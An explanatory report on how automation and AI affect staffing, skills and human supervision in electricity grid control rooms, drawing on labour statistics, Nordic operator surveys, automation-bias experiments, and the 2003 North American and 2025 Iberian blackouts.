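Automatic balancing took over a task that Nordic operators had done by hand and by telephone. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it also reduced the number of operators, because the Nordic system operators keep the size of their control-room staff confidential, according to *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a Swedish thesis on control-room work. The United States publishes a national count of operators, but it varies too much to show a lasting fall or rise, and the official forecast for 2035 is almost the same as the 2025 figure. There is clearer evidence that the work itself is changing.

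### The American figures

The American count covers everyone who coordinates, regulates or distributes electricity or steam, so it includes local network staff as well as transmission operators. The survey estimates below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, the May 2005, May 2007 and May 2011 editions, and a recent count by the bureau. The last two figures come from the bureau's *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, updated in August 2026.

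| Year | Dispatchers | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 11,670 | 5.0% |
| 2005 | 7,520 | 4.3% |
| 2007 | 9,410 | 5.0% |
| 2011 | 11,600 | 3.8% |
| 2024 or shortly before | 9,040 | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 8,600 | – |
| 2035 (forecast) | 8,700 | – |

Between 2002 and 2005 the estimate fell by 36 per cent, and by 2011 it had almost fully recovered. The 95 per cent confidence interval was roughly 10,500 to 12,800 in 2002 and 6,900 to 8,200 in 2005, so sampling error can't explain the fall. Control rooms are also unlikely to have lost a third of their staff and then hired as many back within six years. More likely, employers or the bureau changed which jobs they counted as dispatching.

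The number of dispatchers fell by about 26 per cent from 2002 to 2025 but rose by 14 per cent from 2005 to 2025, so the direction of change depends on the starting year. The 2025 figure also isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the bureau combines several data sources to produce it as the starting point for its forecasts.

Those forecasts have recently changed from a decline to a slight increase. Vault, a careers publisher, quotes an earlier Labor Department forecast that dispatcher jobs would decline by 2033 as smart-grid technology took over tasks such as rerouting power during an outage. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* also lists a projected decline for 2024 to 2034. The August 2026 forecast predicts 100 more dispatchers by 2035, an increase of 1 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. An increase of 100 is too small to distinguish from no change.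 The bureau still expects smart-grid technology to limit the number of dispatchers, but it does not mention AI, so its forecast is little evidence of how recommenders or operating agents will affect these jobs.

The bureau also forecasts a 4 per cent decline for a wider group of 43,700 workers, but it expects all the losses to be among the four-fifths who work in power stations, not among grid operators.

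### Substations without staff

Earlier automation removed jobs outside the control room. At a staffed substation, a worker read the meters and operated the switches when control room operators telephoned. Remote measurement and control let the operators do both themselves. Companies could then leave substations unstaffed and send crews only for maintenance, repairs and work that couldn't be done remotely.

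The potential saving was large, because keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five employees. A week has 168 hours, and after holidays, illness and training an employee might average 34 of them at the post (168 / 34 ≈ 5). Fifty substations with one person always on duty would need 250 employees, while a control room with three posts would need 15, plus the travelling crews.

Control room operators took on some of the work. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) report in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* that upgrades to protection and control equipment have typically vastly increased the alarms and data that operators receive. Operators also depend on field crews to report what they see and hear on site, and Svensson warns that more automation may reduce the information that crews pass on.

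A grid company also needs a plan for when remote control fails. If the link to a substation goes down, operators cannot see or switch its equipment until a crew arrives. One crew can cover a single failure, but not a fault that cuts the links to twenty substations at once. The company therefore has to consider such failures, as well as the normal daily work, when deciding how many crews it needs.

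### Reasons to expect fewer operators

Software and automatic equipment now do most of the dispatching, forecasting and reconnecting that operators did by hand in the 1950s. Marot and colleagues list planned switching, outage studies, emergencies, reporting and organising crews as still largely manual in 2022. They expect that the only process operators will eventually manage in real time is responding to failures that automatic reclosing cannot clear. If they are right, grids will need far fewer operators for routine real-time work.

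Merging control rooms would reduce staffing more. Two rooms with three posts each need about 30 employees, while a single room with four posts needs about 20. Some of Svensson's interviewees expect one centre to control many hydropower plants. Two others, from an equipment supplier and the nuclear industry, suggested that operators in one centre might run several kinds of energy plant at once. These expectations are for power stations, and grid control rooms may be harder to merge because their operators need local knowledge.

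Companies could cut posts without dismissing anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 3,400 openings a year in the wider group of 43,700 workers, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. At that rate of about 8 per cent a year, a company that filled no vacancies would lose a third of its staff in five years.

Retirements may also leave companies with little choice but to automate. POWER's *Bridging the Gap* cites an International Energy Agency finding that 1.4 workers retire for every new entrant to grid-related jobs in advanced economies. The ratio covers line workers and many other trades, so it does not measure the shortage of operators. A shortage also does not mean there is less work to do.

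### Reasons to expect as many, or more

Wind and solar power make the grid less predictable. Marot and colleagues explain that every project to connect new generation also requires outages on existing lines, and each outage means more people to coordinate and more chances for mistakes. Operators also deal with more outside parties, including neighbouring system operators, regional coordination centres, and local networks that now send power back to the transmission grid. In the Nordic countries, trading periods changed from an hour to 15 minutes, so operators now manage four periods in the time they used to have for one.

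AI could absorb this extra work, but how much work it saves depends partly on how long people spend checking its output. Suppose operators face 30 ten-minute tasks an hour. That is 300 minutes of work, enough for five people. The number of tasks then doubles to 60, and AI handles 80 per cent of them, or 48.

| Time to check each AI task | Work on the other 12 tasks | Checking | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
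| None | 120 minutes | 0 minutes | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 120 minutes | 96 minutes | 3.6 |
| 4 minutes | 120 minutes | 192 minutes | 5.2 |

Without AI, the control room would need ten people to handle the new workload. With AI and four-minute checks, it needs slightly more than the original five. AI therefore nearly halves the staff required, but staff numbers alone would not show this reduction because they still rise slightly.

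At least one control room has created a dedicated role for recalculating the grid's security limits. A respondent to Svensson's survey said that someone now does this around the clock, which has made the process more efficient. Staffing such a post takes about five employees, who are either new hires or moved from other duties. Two engineers in the same survey expected more posts, one of them because people would have to supervise new systems.

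The consultancy ScottMadden likewise expects control rooms to need additional highly skilled staff, such as a diagnostic team that studies data from sensors and customers' meters and makes recommendations to operators. However, a good AI recommender might do much of that team's work.

### What operators say has changed

Svensson interviewed 18 people from transmission, hydropower, nuclear power and related fields. Nine of them had worked as operators. Fifteen people in Nordic transmission control rooms answered a separate questionnaire. A contact at each company was supposed to pass it on, but some contacts never replied, so the answers may not represent all Nordic operators. The answers distinguish what people had experienced over five years from what they expected next.

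| Role | Changes reported | Changes expected |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing engineer | More monitoring and stress because of wind power; new tools | Software does most of the balancing |
| Switching engineer | None | – |
| Power system analyst | A new way to calculate line capacity, with new tools and daily international meetings | The same method in more markets; new balancing processes |
| Engineer on duty | More events to report; electricity prices now part of daily work | More posts; more training for rare events; software that proposes remedies |

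Most of the reported changes come from renewable energy, market rules and ordinary software, and few if any from AI. Switching, one of the oldest parts of the job, had not changed at all for those who do it. An interviewee from hydropower said the work had shifted from monitoring to taking action over the past ten to twenty years. Many interviewees feared that operators would instead end up watching automatic systems until something went wrong.

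One respondent with balancing duties already spent much of their time validating forecasts of production and consumption, and expected this to increase with automation. An analyst said "we double-check everything" and wanted to automate the checks. Automating them would save time only if staff could trust the tools, but nine of the 15 respondents were dissatisfied with the ones they had. Several complained of bugs, poor introductions to new software and developers who ignored what users needed.

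Even so, 12 of the 15 thought that more automated tools would make their work more efficient, and the other three were neutral. Nine were optimistic about such tools. One unconvinced engineer said that operators mostly learn from automation how to find bugs and how algorithms work, and doubted that operators wanted these skills.

Operators' work on local networks has changed in similar ways. The trade magazine Electric Energy Online describes operators who now have to investigate problems and run simulations in addition to directing work on the network. They also need to understand software that isolates a fault and restores supply around it, which they used to do themselves.

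### From switching to planning

Marot and colleagues expect operators to become planners who intervene in real time only when automation is missing or does not work as expected. They compare this to flying, where pilots used to steer continuously but now plan most of the route in advance, let the autopilot follow it and adjust it occasionally. Airliners also lost their radio operators and flight engineers, so the comparison leaves open how many operators a control room would need.

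Suppose a line is likely to overload at 5 pm. Today an operator might watch the load rise and order a fix at 4.45. A planner would compare wind forecasts at 1 pm, choose a grid layout for the evening, and set the conditions under which software may change it. The planner would also prepare a second layout in case the wind drops. By 5 pm, the planner should already be planning for the next morning.

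This makes the inputs to the software more important. An interviewee from a system operator told Svensson that operators will have to make more decisions early, about the data that go into a calculation, and fewer close to the time of delivery. A wrong input can lead to wrong automatic decisions, as the understated line capacity did in Nordic balancing.

One analyst in the survey foresaw a conflict between monitoring the grid's current state and preparing for the next day. A company can avoid this by assigning the two tasks to different people, but then it eliminates fewer positions.

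### Two people with work for five

Suppose routine work keeps five people busy in a control room, and AI takes over 80 per cent of it. The remaining routine work is enough for one person, but the company keeps two on each shift so that someone can cover breaks and busy periods. If it takes five employees to fill each post across all shifts, the total staff falls from 25 to 10.

If the AI then fails, each hour brings five person-hours of work and two people can do only two, so the backlog grows by three person-hours every hour. If the AI returns after two hours, the backlog is six person-hours. Current work again takes up one person's time, and the other needs six hours to clear the backlog. Calling in three colleagues during the failure would stop the backlog from growing, but the five people would have no time to reduce it.

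Some of this work can wait. The operators can postpone maintenance and leave the reports for later, which might reduce the urgent work to three person-hours an hour. Two people would still fall behind. How many people the shift needs then depends on how much urgent work can safely wait and how soon help arrives:

N ≥ E − B / T

N is the number of people on shift, E is the urgent work that arrives each hour without the AI, B is the amount of urgent work that can safely wait, and T is the number of hours until enough help arrives. E and B are in person-hours. If B is 0.5, the shift needs at least:

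| Conditions | Urgent work per hour (E) | Help arrives in 1 hour | Help arrives in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 3 | 3 people | 1 person |
| Storm | 6 | 6 people | 4 people |

Two people are enough on a calm day if help arrives within half an hour, but too few in a storm even if it arrives in 15 minutes. The formula underestimates how many people are needed, because it assumes that the operators know at once what the AI had been doing and can divide the work evenly. If none of the urgent work can wait, B is zero and the shift needs enough people to do all of it from the start.

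In setting minimum staffing, the company therefore has to consider the work that returns to operators when the AI fails, including during a storm, and not just the work left over when the AI is running. Because learned models tend to do worse in unfamiliar conditions, a failure may well come when the control room is already busy. Staffing rules may also set a minimum.

One solution is to keep five qualified people in the building but give three of them planning work that they can drop at any time. This fits the planner's role that Marot and colleagues describe. The company gets better plans and a quick response to failures, but it cuts few if any jobs.

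Another solution is to reduce the work that returns to operators when the AI fails. If simpler backup software could do half of the AI's work, operators would have three person-hours of work each hour instead of five, and less if staff postponed maintenance. The backup would have to be independent of the AI so that the same fault did not disable both.

Borrowing staff from another control room is less reliable. If the two rooms use the same AI, a faulty update could leave both short of people at the same time.

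### Learning the job without the routine work

Power plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years of training and experience to become fully competent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Electric Energy Online says it can take a year for a new control-room operator to become really productive. An engineer at the New Jersey utility PSE&G told the magazine that the training covers hundreds of specifications and procedures, some of which operators have to recall in an emergency.

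An interviewee from a system operator told Svensson that human operators now get much of their training by making decisions and running the grid, and that this will be harder if a computer makes the decisions.

In Jens Rasmussen's model of decision-making, which Marot and colleagues apply to control rooms, a new operator goes through every step: noticing an alarm, gathering information, diagnosing the problem, comparing options, planning the switching and carrying it out. Experienced operators can skip steps because they recognise the situation. If AI does the early steps, new operators may see only a finished proposal and have little chance to learn to recognise situations themselves.

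The amount of practice also depends on how many people share the remaining work. Suppose a trainee must handle 200 routine jobs under supervision, and everyone on the old five-person shift handled 100 a year. Training then took two years. After AI takes 80 per cent of the jobs, the figures are:

| People on shift | Jobs per person each year | Time to handle 200 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 4 years |
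| 5 | 20 | 10 years |

Keeping five people provides better cover if the AI fails, but each gets less practice. The work that remains may also be the hardest, and so less suitable for beginners. Either way, the company has to replace the practice that the job no longer provides, using simulators or planned shifts without the AI.

PNNL has trained operators from four utilities in its simulated control room, where the trainer periodically asked questions to check how well they understood the situation. The laboratory offers credit towards operators' NERC certification to encourage companies to take part, and has added training in how AI works. One of Svensson's respondents wanted the training room to have the same layout as the real one, because communication between operators matters most during a disturbance.

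Such training takes staff away from their posts, but covering for them would require few extra employees. One extra eight-hour training day every two weeks would reduce an employee's average time at the post from 34 hours a week to 30. Each post would then need 5.6 employees instead of 5, so a control room with two posts would need about one more person.

Simulators cannot teach trainees what experienced operators know but nobody has recorded. T&D World's *Aging Infrastructure, Aging Workforce* describes a storm at a cooperative utility in the American Midwest, where control room operators could see alarms but struggled to work out what was happening on one local line. Crews had modified the line over the years, and only a veteran operator knew that power could reach it by another route. The company's records did not show this route, so a simulator or an AI tool built from them would have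 omitted it too. A trainee might have heard about it while working a shift beside the veteran. If the company plans to replace such shifts with AI, it needs to have its experienced operators correct the grid model before they retire.

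## How well do people supervise automation that is usually right?

An operator who does less routine work gets less practice, but still has to step in when the automation fails. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Those remaining tasks include the rarest and hardest cases, and people no longer do the everyday work that would have prepared them for these.

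Most later experiments support her, but few of them used experienced operators, and there is little evidence from grid control rooms.

### What the operator loses

An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching the automation may perform like a beginner.

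Suppose software has controlled a grid's voltage for two years and then fails. The operator takes over but connects too much equipment, and the voltage rises too far. The operator can't tell whether the high reading comes from a second fault or from their own last action, and correcting it adds to their work. Bainbridge concludes that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, because something has probably already gone wrong.

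Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have their skills.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system within two minutes has no time for this and must act on very little information.

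Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Asking staff to write down readings doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

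### Four different faults

"The operator failed to intervene" can describe four different faults, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, a faulty meter might read too high, and software might respond by lowering the voltage in one area until it is close to its lower limit.

| Fault | What happens in this case | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The operator doesn't see the voltage falling | An independent alarm |
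| Not understanding | The operator sees low voltage but blames a failed line | A display of the readings the software is using |
| Not daring to overrule | The operator suspects the meter but assumes the software knows better, or fears blame | Clear authority to intervene, and managers who support its use |
| No longer being able to do the work | The operator stops the software but can't restore the voltage by hand | Regular practice |

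Endsley likewise separates detecting a failure from understanding the state of the system, in a presentation on aircraft automation. Automation can make a fault harder to detect by compensating for it. Bainbridge warns that this may hide a trend until it is beyond control, and recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

The third fault is harder to study in a laboratory, where a participant who overrules the computer doesn't risk a blackout or a disciplinary hearing. But people do not always defer to machines. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She also cites a study in which people left most decisions to a computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy.

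### Taking over after a failure

The broadest test of Bainbridge's argument is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by four researchers. Three of them, in a team of four that included Wickens and Onnasch, later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). The "lumberjack effect" is that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

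The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

This is the version without ties. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, which form three pairs. If more automation gives better performance in two pairs and worse performance in one, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A value of 1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse. The averages were:

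| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and a person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off is clearest in the first two rows. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the awareness result barely met it. Because the method uses ranks, it can't show how many seconds people lost when taking over or how many more errors they made.

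Endsley and a colleague ran one of the 18 experiments in 1995, using an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) to automate a navigation task. They gave participants different amounts of control and then made the system fail. Participants who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control participants had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a τ of −0.84 for both takeover performance and awareness.

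Other experiments gave different results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested several ways of sharing a changing control task between a person and a computer. With more automation, situation awareness improved (τ = 0.60), takeover performance hardly changed (τ = 0.03), and participants reported a higher workload (τ = 0.80). A system operator therefore can't assume its own staff will follow the average.

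The meta-analysis also compared kinds of automation to find which does the most harm. It divided automated work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Six experiments compared automation that stopped at analysis with automation that helped choose or carry out actions. In these experiments, the average τ was higher for normal performance, at 0.68, and much lower for takeover, at −0.90.

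For grids, this would put the main risk at the step from a tool that speeds up work to one that recommends actions, before any AI can operate a switch. However, the individual results imply that the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments. That is a reason to test recommenders for this effect, but too little evidence to show that the boundary lies at that step in a control room.

### Automation bias

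Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two types. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a screening tool misses a dangerous pair of line failures and the operator does not check further. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a tool proposes splitting a substation and the operator agrees, even though the split would overload a line.

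Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, studied careless checking and errors of commission in a simulated industrial process. A computer diagnosed faults, and participants could check its diagnosis against the raw data. Many checked less than they needed to. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least, but some who checked too little still avoided the error. Counting only the errors in a trial would therefore underestimate how many operators have stopped checking properly.

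*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* compared aids that offered different amounts of help. An alarm that identifies a specific problem provides more automation than a general warning, but less than a system that also advises what to do. In the meta-analysis, this study's correlation (τ) between degree of automation and performance was 0.91 in normal operation and −0.82 when people had to take over. People therefore tended to perform worst after losing the aids that had helped them most.

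To find out whether GridOptions has a similar effect, TenneT would need to record how often its operators accept a bad plan.

### How a check becomes a click

An operator using the kind of AI that NERC calls decision support may come to do little more than press "OK", even if they checked carefully at first.

Suppose a recommender makes ten proposals a shift, one in 500 contains a serious error, and a full check takes four minutes. An operator who checks every proposal will spend an average of about 33 hours on checks for every error found. The operator will encounter an error about once every 50 shifts, which is about every four months for someone who works 34 hours a week in 12-hour shifts.

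Each correct proposal gives the operator another reason to shorten the next check. They may first stop rerunning the simulation, then read only the summary, and finally look only for a green mark. On most days these shortcuts cause no harm and leave more time for outages and phone calls. A manager who counts approvals per hour would see an improvement. The log would look the same with or without the shortcuts, because it records approvals but not whether the operator examined the proposal.

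More diligence would solve only part of the problem. Bainbridge points out that companies install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The person therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. For a switching plan, that might mean confirming that nobody is working on the line and that the plan resembles ones that have worked before. These checks are useful, but they wouldn't reveal that the software had used the wrong line limit.

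### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. In its 2004 final report, the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force named a failure of the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, as one of the causes. The alarm software was ordinary control-room software and did not use AI.

| Time | Event |
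|---|---|
| 2.14 pm | The alarm program stops working |
| 2.41 pm | The server running the program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 2.54 pm | The backup fails too |
| 3.05 pm | A major transmission line touches a tree and trips |
| 3.08 pm | Technical staff finish restarting the server, but the alarms still don't work |
| 3.32 and 3.41 pm | Two more major lines trip |
| About 3.42 pm | An operator tells the technical staff that the alarms are not working |
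| 4.06 pm | Another major line trips, and the failures begin to spread rapidly |

The operators worked for almost an hour and a half without knowing that they had no alarms. The program had stalled while processing an alarm and gave no sign that it had stopped, so the screen looked the same as it would have if nothing were wrong. The server failure automatically alerted the technical staff, but after the restart they did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

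FirstEnergy's operators did get other warnings, because people at neighbouring companies telephoned about tripped lines and unusual readings. But the operators had received no alarms, so they did not recognise how serious the situation was. This is an error of omission, and it involved the first two faults in the table. The operators did not notice that the alarm system had failed, so they misunderstood the state of the grid.

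The alarm failure was one of several causes. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and MISO could not give an effective warning because of problems with its monitoring software. With working alarms, though, FirstEnergy's operators would have had a better chance to reduce the load on the remaining lines.

A simple independent check could detect this kind of failure. The alarm program could send a test signal every minute to a separate device, which would sound if two signals in a row failed to arrive, so operators would learn of the failure within about two minutes. A recommender needs a similar check, because an empty list of proposals could mean either no congestion or a stopped program.

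### Remedies

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to planted failures of a diagnostic aid during training and only told others that the aid could fail. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but some insufficient checking remained.

Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a computer fail more often during real work, because operators will stop trusting it. Planting the errors in a simulator avoids most of that risk. If one proposal in 500 contains a serious error and an operator sees ten proposals a shift, a training day with five planted errors shows the operator as many as 250 normal shifts would on average, which is more than a year and a half of work. The trainer should vary the errors, because operators who see only wrong line limits may learn to check nothing else.

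Bainbridge says that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as responses to particular events. She also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Once a day, for example, a grid operator might plan a congestion remedy before seeing the recommender's list.

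That practice would also keep the operator involved in choosing actions, which the 2014 meta-analysis recommends where the operator's ability to take over matters. The meta-analysis found no medium degree of automation that provided most of the benefit without the harm, although some earlier researchers had thought this possible. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk at takeover, so a company has to decide how much performance in normal operation it will give up to reduce that risk.

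There is less evidence that better displays help. The meta-analysis found no evidence that the way an experiment displayed the automated process affected the trade-off, but it included too few experiments to rule out an effect. Bainbridge also argues that people remember information better when they have to think about it, so a display that makes everything obvious may teach them less about the process.

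Explanations and displayed uncertainty could help with the second fault, not understanding, but both can mislead. An explanation calculated from a wrong line limit may be clear and consistent but still wrong. A recommender that reports 95 per cent confidence may be unable to detect that a power station has declared a false output, as happened at TenneT. Leyli-abadi and colleagues claim that showing several options keeps trust at the right level, but this needs to be tested with some bad options included.

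Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Another study found that people did better by hand in a simple control task, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator with many tasks. A recommender might therefore help control room operators more during a storm than on a calm day, provided they have used it often enough to know its faults.

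### From laboratories and cockpits to grids

Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with expert operators in a full nuclear power station simulator. Software helped the crews carry out test procedures, with three degrees of automation and a manual condition for comparison. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling a fault, and one measure of awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

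Wickens and colleagues object that the software never failed. The fault was a power station valve that did not close, and working software might well help operators deal with that. They also point out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators' ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to real control rooms.

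Both kinds of failure occur on a grid. If lightning disconnects a line while the recommender works normally, the nuclear experiment is the closer comparison, and more automation may help. If the recommender uses a wrong limit, the meta-analysis is more relevant. A control-room trial that tests only line failures would not show how operators handle a faulty recommender.

Even so, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that simple experiments can predict performance in complex work, because complex systems may differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. Research in other industries also suggests some caution about applying the laboratory average everywhere. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, studied rail signalling, where people control a large network remotely, as they do in grid operation. Participants reported less workload with more automation, even during disruption, and their performance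 varied least at the highest level of automation. But disruption to train services is not the same as a failure of the automation. In research on partly automated driving, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, while others did not, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

Pilots and drivers usually control one vehicle, whereas grid operators share a network with other control rooms. A colleague may notice what one operator misses, but a fault can also spread before anyone has put the information together. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) cites power grids as a classic example of a tightly coupled system, in which one event quickly leads to another and people have little chance to intervene. It also notes that human operators can improvise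 in ways that current AI can't.

Records from one local network show how abruptly the operator's role can change. Haass, Warrender and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid*, analysed 31 days of control-system logs from a utility in the north-eastern United States. They measured automation as:

level of automation = actions by machines / all actions by machines and people

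with both numbers averaged over ten minutes. If machines take eight of ten actions, the level is 0.8. From the fourth day to the ninth, the network ran with steady, high automation. Then a snowstorm arrived, and the level swung repeatedly between high and low as equipment isolated faults and operators worked to restore supply.

The logs recorded who acted but not how decisions were made, so they can't show whether the calm days had made anyone less attentive. Haass and colleagues say the effect of rapid grid automation on operators is poorly understood.

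Bainbridge notes that staff who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at controlling a process and thinking about it. Grid operators still plan switching, handle outages and restore supply, so they may have lost less skill than people who watch a more reliable plant. As AI takes over more of that work, laboratory results may apply to them more closely.

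## When does human supervision stop being meaningful?

Operators miss errors when their attention fades, but even an attentive operator may be unable to correct one. Supervision is meaningful only if the operator has the time, information, skill and authority to change a wrong outcome. Diplomats and lawyers have long debated "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, and similar questions now arise for infrastructure.

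Sharma and Pursiainen take their conditions from the EU's AI Act and from international technical standards. The Act requires overseers with competence, training and authority and, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. They conclude from the standards that people must be able to monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. A control-room operator may have all of this and still be helpless, because all the evidence comes from the AI or because there is no safe alternative.

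### Six conditions

The operator first needs time to judge. In simple terms:

time until harm ≥ time to notice + time to judge + time to act

Suppose an AI system makes a switching error at a substation and overloads a line, which will trip after ten minutes. The operator notices after two minutes, takes five more to find the cause, and needs another four to reverse the switching. Each step is reasonably quick, but the line trips a minute before the operator finishes.

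Some of the operator's information must come from outside the AI. Suppose software estimates the output of rooftop solar panels and schedules power stations to match. If panels producing 500 MW have disconnected but the operator's screen uses the same estimate, the schedule looks correct. Meters at the substations that feed local networks would show demand 500 MW higher than expected, so the operator can find the error by checking them. If the operator asks the AI to explain its schedule instead, the explanation will be based on the wrong estimate.

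To supervise an AI agent, an operator needs accurate readings and an understanding of the agent's reasons. Suppose an agent lowers a power station's output although no line is overloaded. It may be preparing for an outage that starts in three hours, or it may have misread the date of the outage. The operator can see the correct flows and limits but can't judge the change without knowing why the agent made it.

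The operator must also have the authority to intervene. Zhang and colleagues, who designed A-CPES, point out that nobody can withdraw a signed commitment, so people can only audit an agent's deals afterwards. If an agent has sold the next hour's use of a battery to a neighbouring system operator, the local operator may see that its own grid needs the battery but have no right to take it back.

Stopping the AI helps only if there is a safe alternative. Suppose an AI has scheduled batteries for the evening peak, and at 5.50 pm the operator discovers that the batteries will be empty by 6.30. The only spare power station takes 90 minutes to start, so the operator would have had to start it by 5 pm. The operator has correct information and full authority, but the only remedy left is to disconnect customers.

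Finally, someone needs the skill to carry out the alternative. If the grid needs a new schedule every 15 minutes, and an operator takes 40 minutes to make one after two years without doing it by hand, the right to take over is of little use. Zhang and colleagues warn that measures of the agent's performance do not detect this loss of skill. Their drills without the agent therefore test whether staff can take over on the original time scale.

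An operator needs all six conditions at once. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold in only 53 per cent of cases (0.9⁶). In practice they are likely to fail together, because a storm, for example, leaves the operator less time, produces doubtful readings and creates situations that nobody has practised. All six might then hold in more than 53 per cent of cases, but the failures would be concentrated on the days when the operator is most needed.

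### How many decisions can two people check?

Even when there is enough time to check any one decision, there may be too many decisions to check them all. Suppose two operators each spend half their time checking AI decisions, and each check takes five minutes. Together they can check 12 decisions an hour. Suppose also that one AI decision in 10,000 is wrong and that a check catches 80 per cent of errors. All these figures are assumptions, but they show what happens when the AI makes decisions faster and the number of operators doesn't change.

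| | 12 decisions an hour | 60 decisions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 105,120 | 525,600 |
| Share checked | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions a year | About 10.5 | About 52.5 |
| Errors caught | About 8 | About 8 |
| Errors missed | About 2 | About 44 |

The operators complete the same number of checks and catch the same number of errors in both cases, so a manager who looks only at those two figures would see no change. But the share of errors they catch falls from 80 per cent to 16 per cent. If the company still requires a person to approve every decision, the operators have to approve 48 an hour without examining them. NERC's warning about a human in the loop "in name only" fits this control room.

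The company has several ways to respond:

- **Shorter checks.** The operators could look at all 60 decisions for one minute each. This is better only if a one-minute check catches more than 16 per cent of errors.
- **More staff.** Checking everything for five minutes would take ten people at half their time instead of two.
- **Better selection.** If the fifth of decisions that the operators check contained half of the errors, they would catch about 21 a year and miss about 32. The selection should not depend on the AI's own confidence, which can be misplaced.
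- **A more reliable AI.** To bring the missed errors back to two a year, the AI would have to be wrong only once in 210,000 decisions. At 60 decisions an hour, that is one error every 146 days or so, and it would take years of operation to confirm.

The company also has to consider how much harm the missed errors do. If each of the 44 only makes a schedule slightly more expensive, together they may cost less than the extra staff. But one error that overloads the lines into a city could cost far more than the other 43 combined. It therefore makes sense to reserve the five-minute checks for decisions that could do serious or irreversible harm.

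Even these figures are optimistic. The operators spend more than 1,000 hours on checks for each error they catch, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that operators would not keep catching 80 per cent of errors under those conditions.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from the European association of system operators, lists causes such as oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators. The official investigation did not attribute the blackout to AI. The event is relevant to supervision because investigators documented its timing closely, and control room staff had hours to decide at one stage but no time at another.

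Voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power or when too little equipment absorbs reactive power. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, operators switch these reactors by hand.

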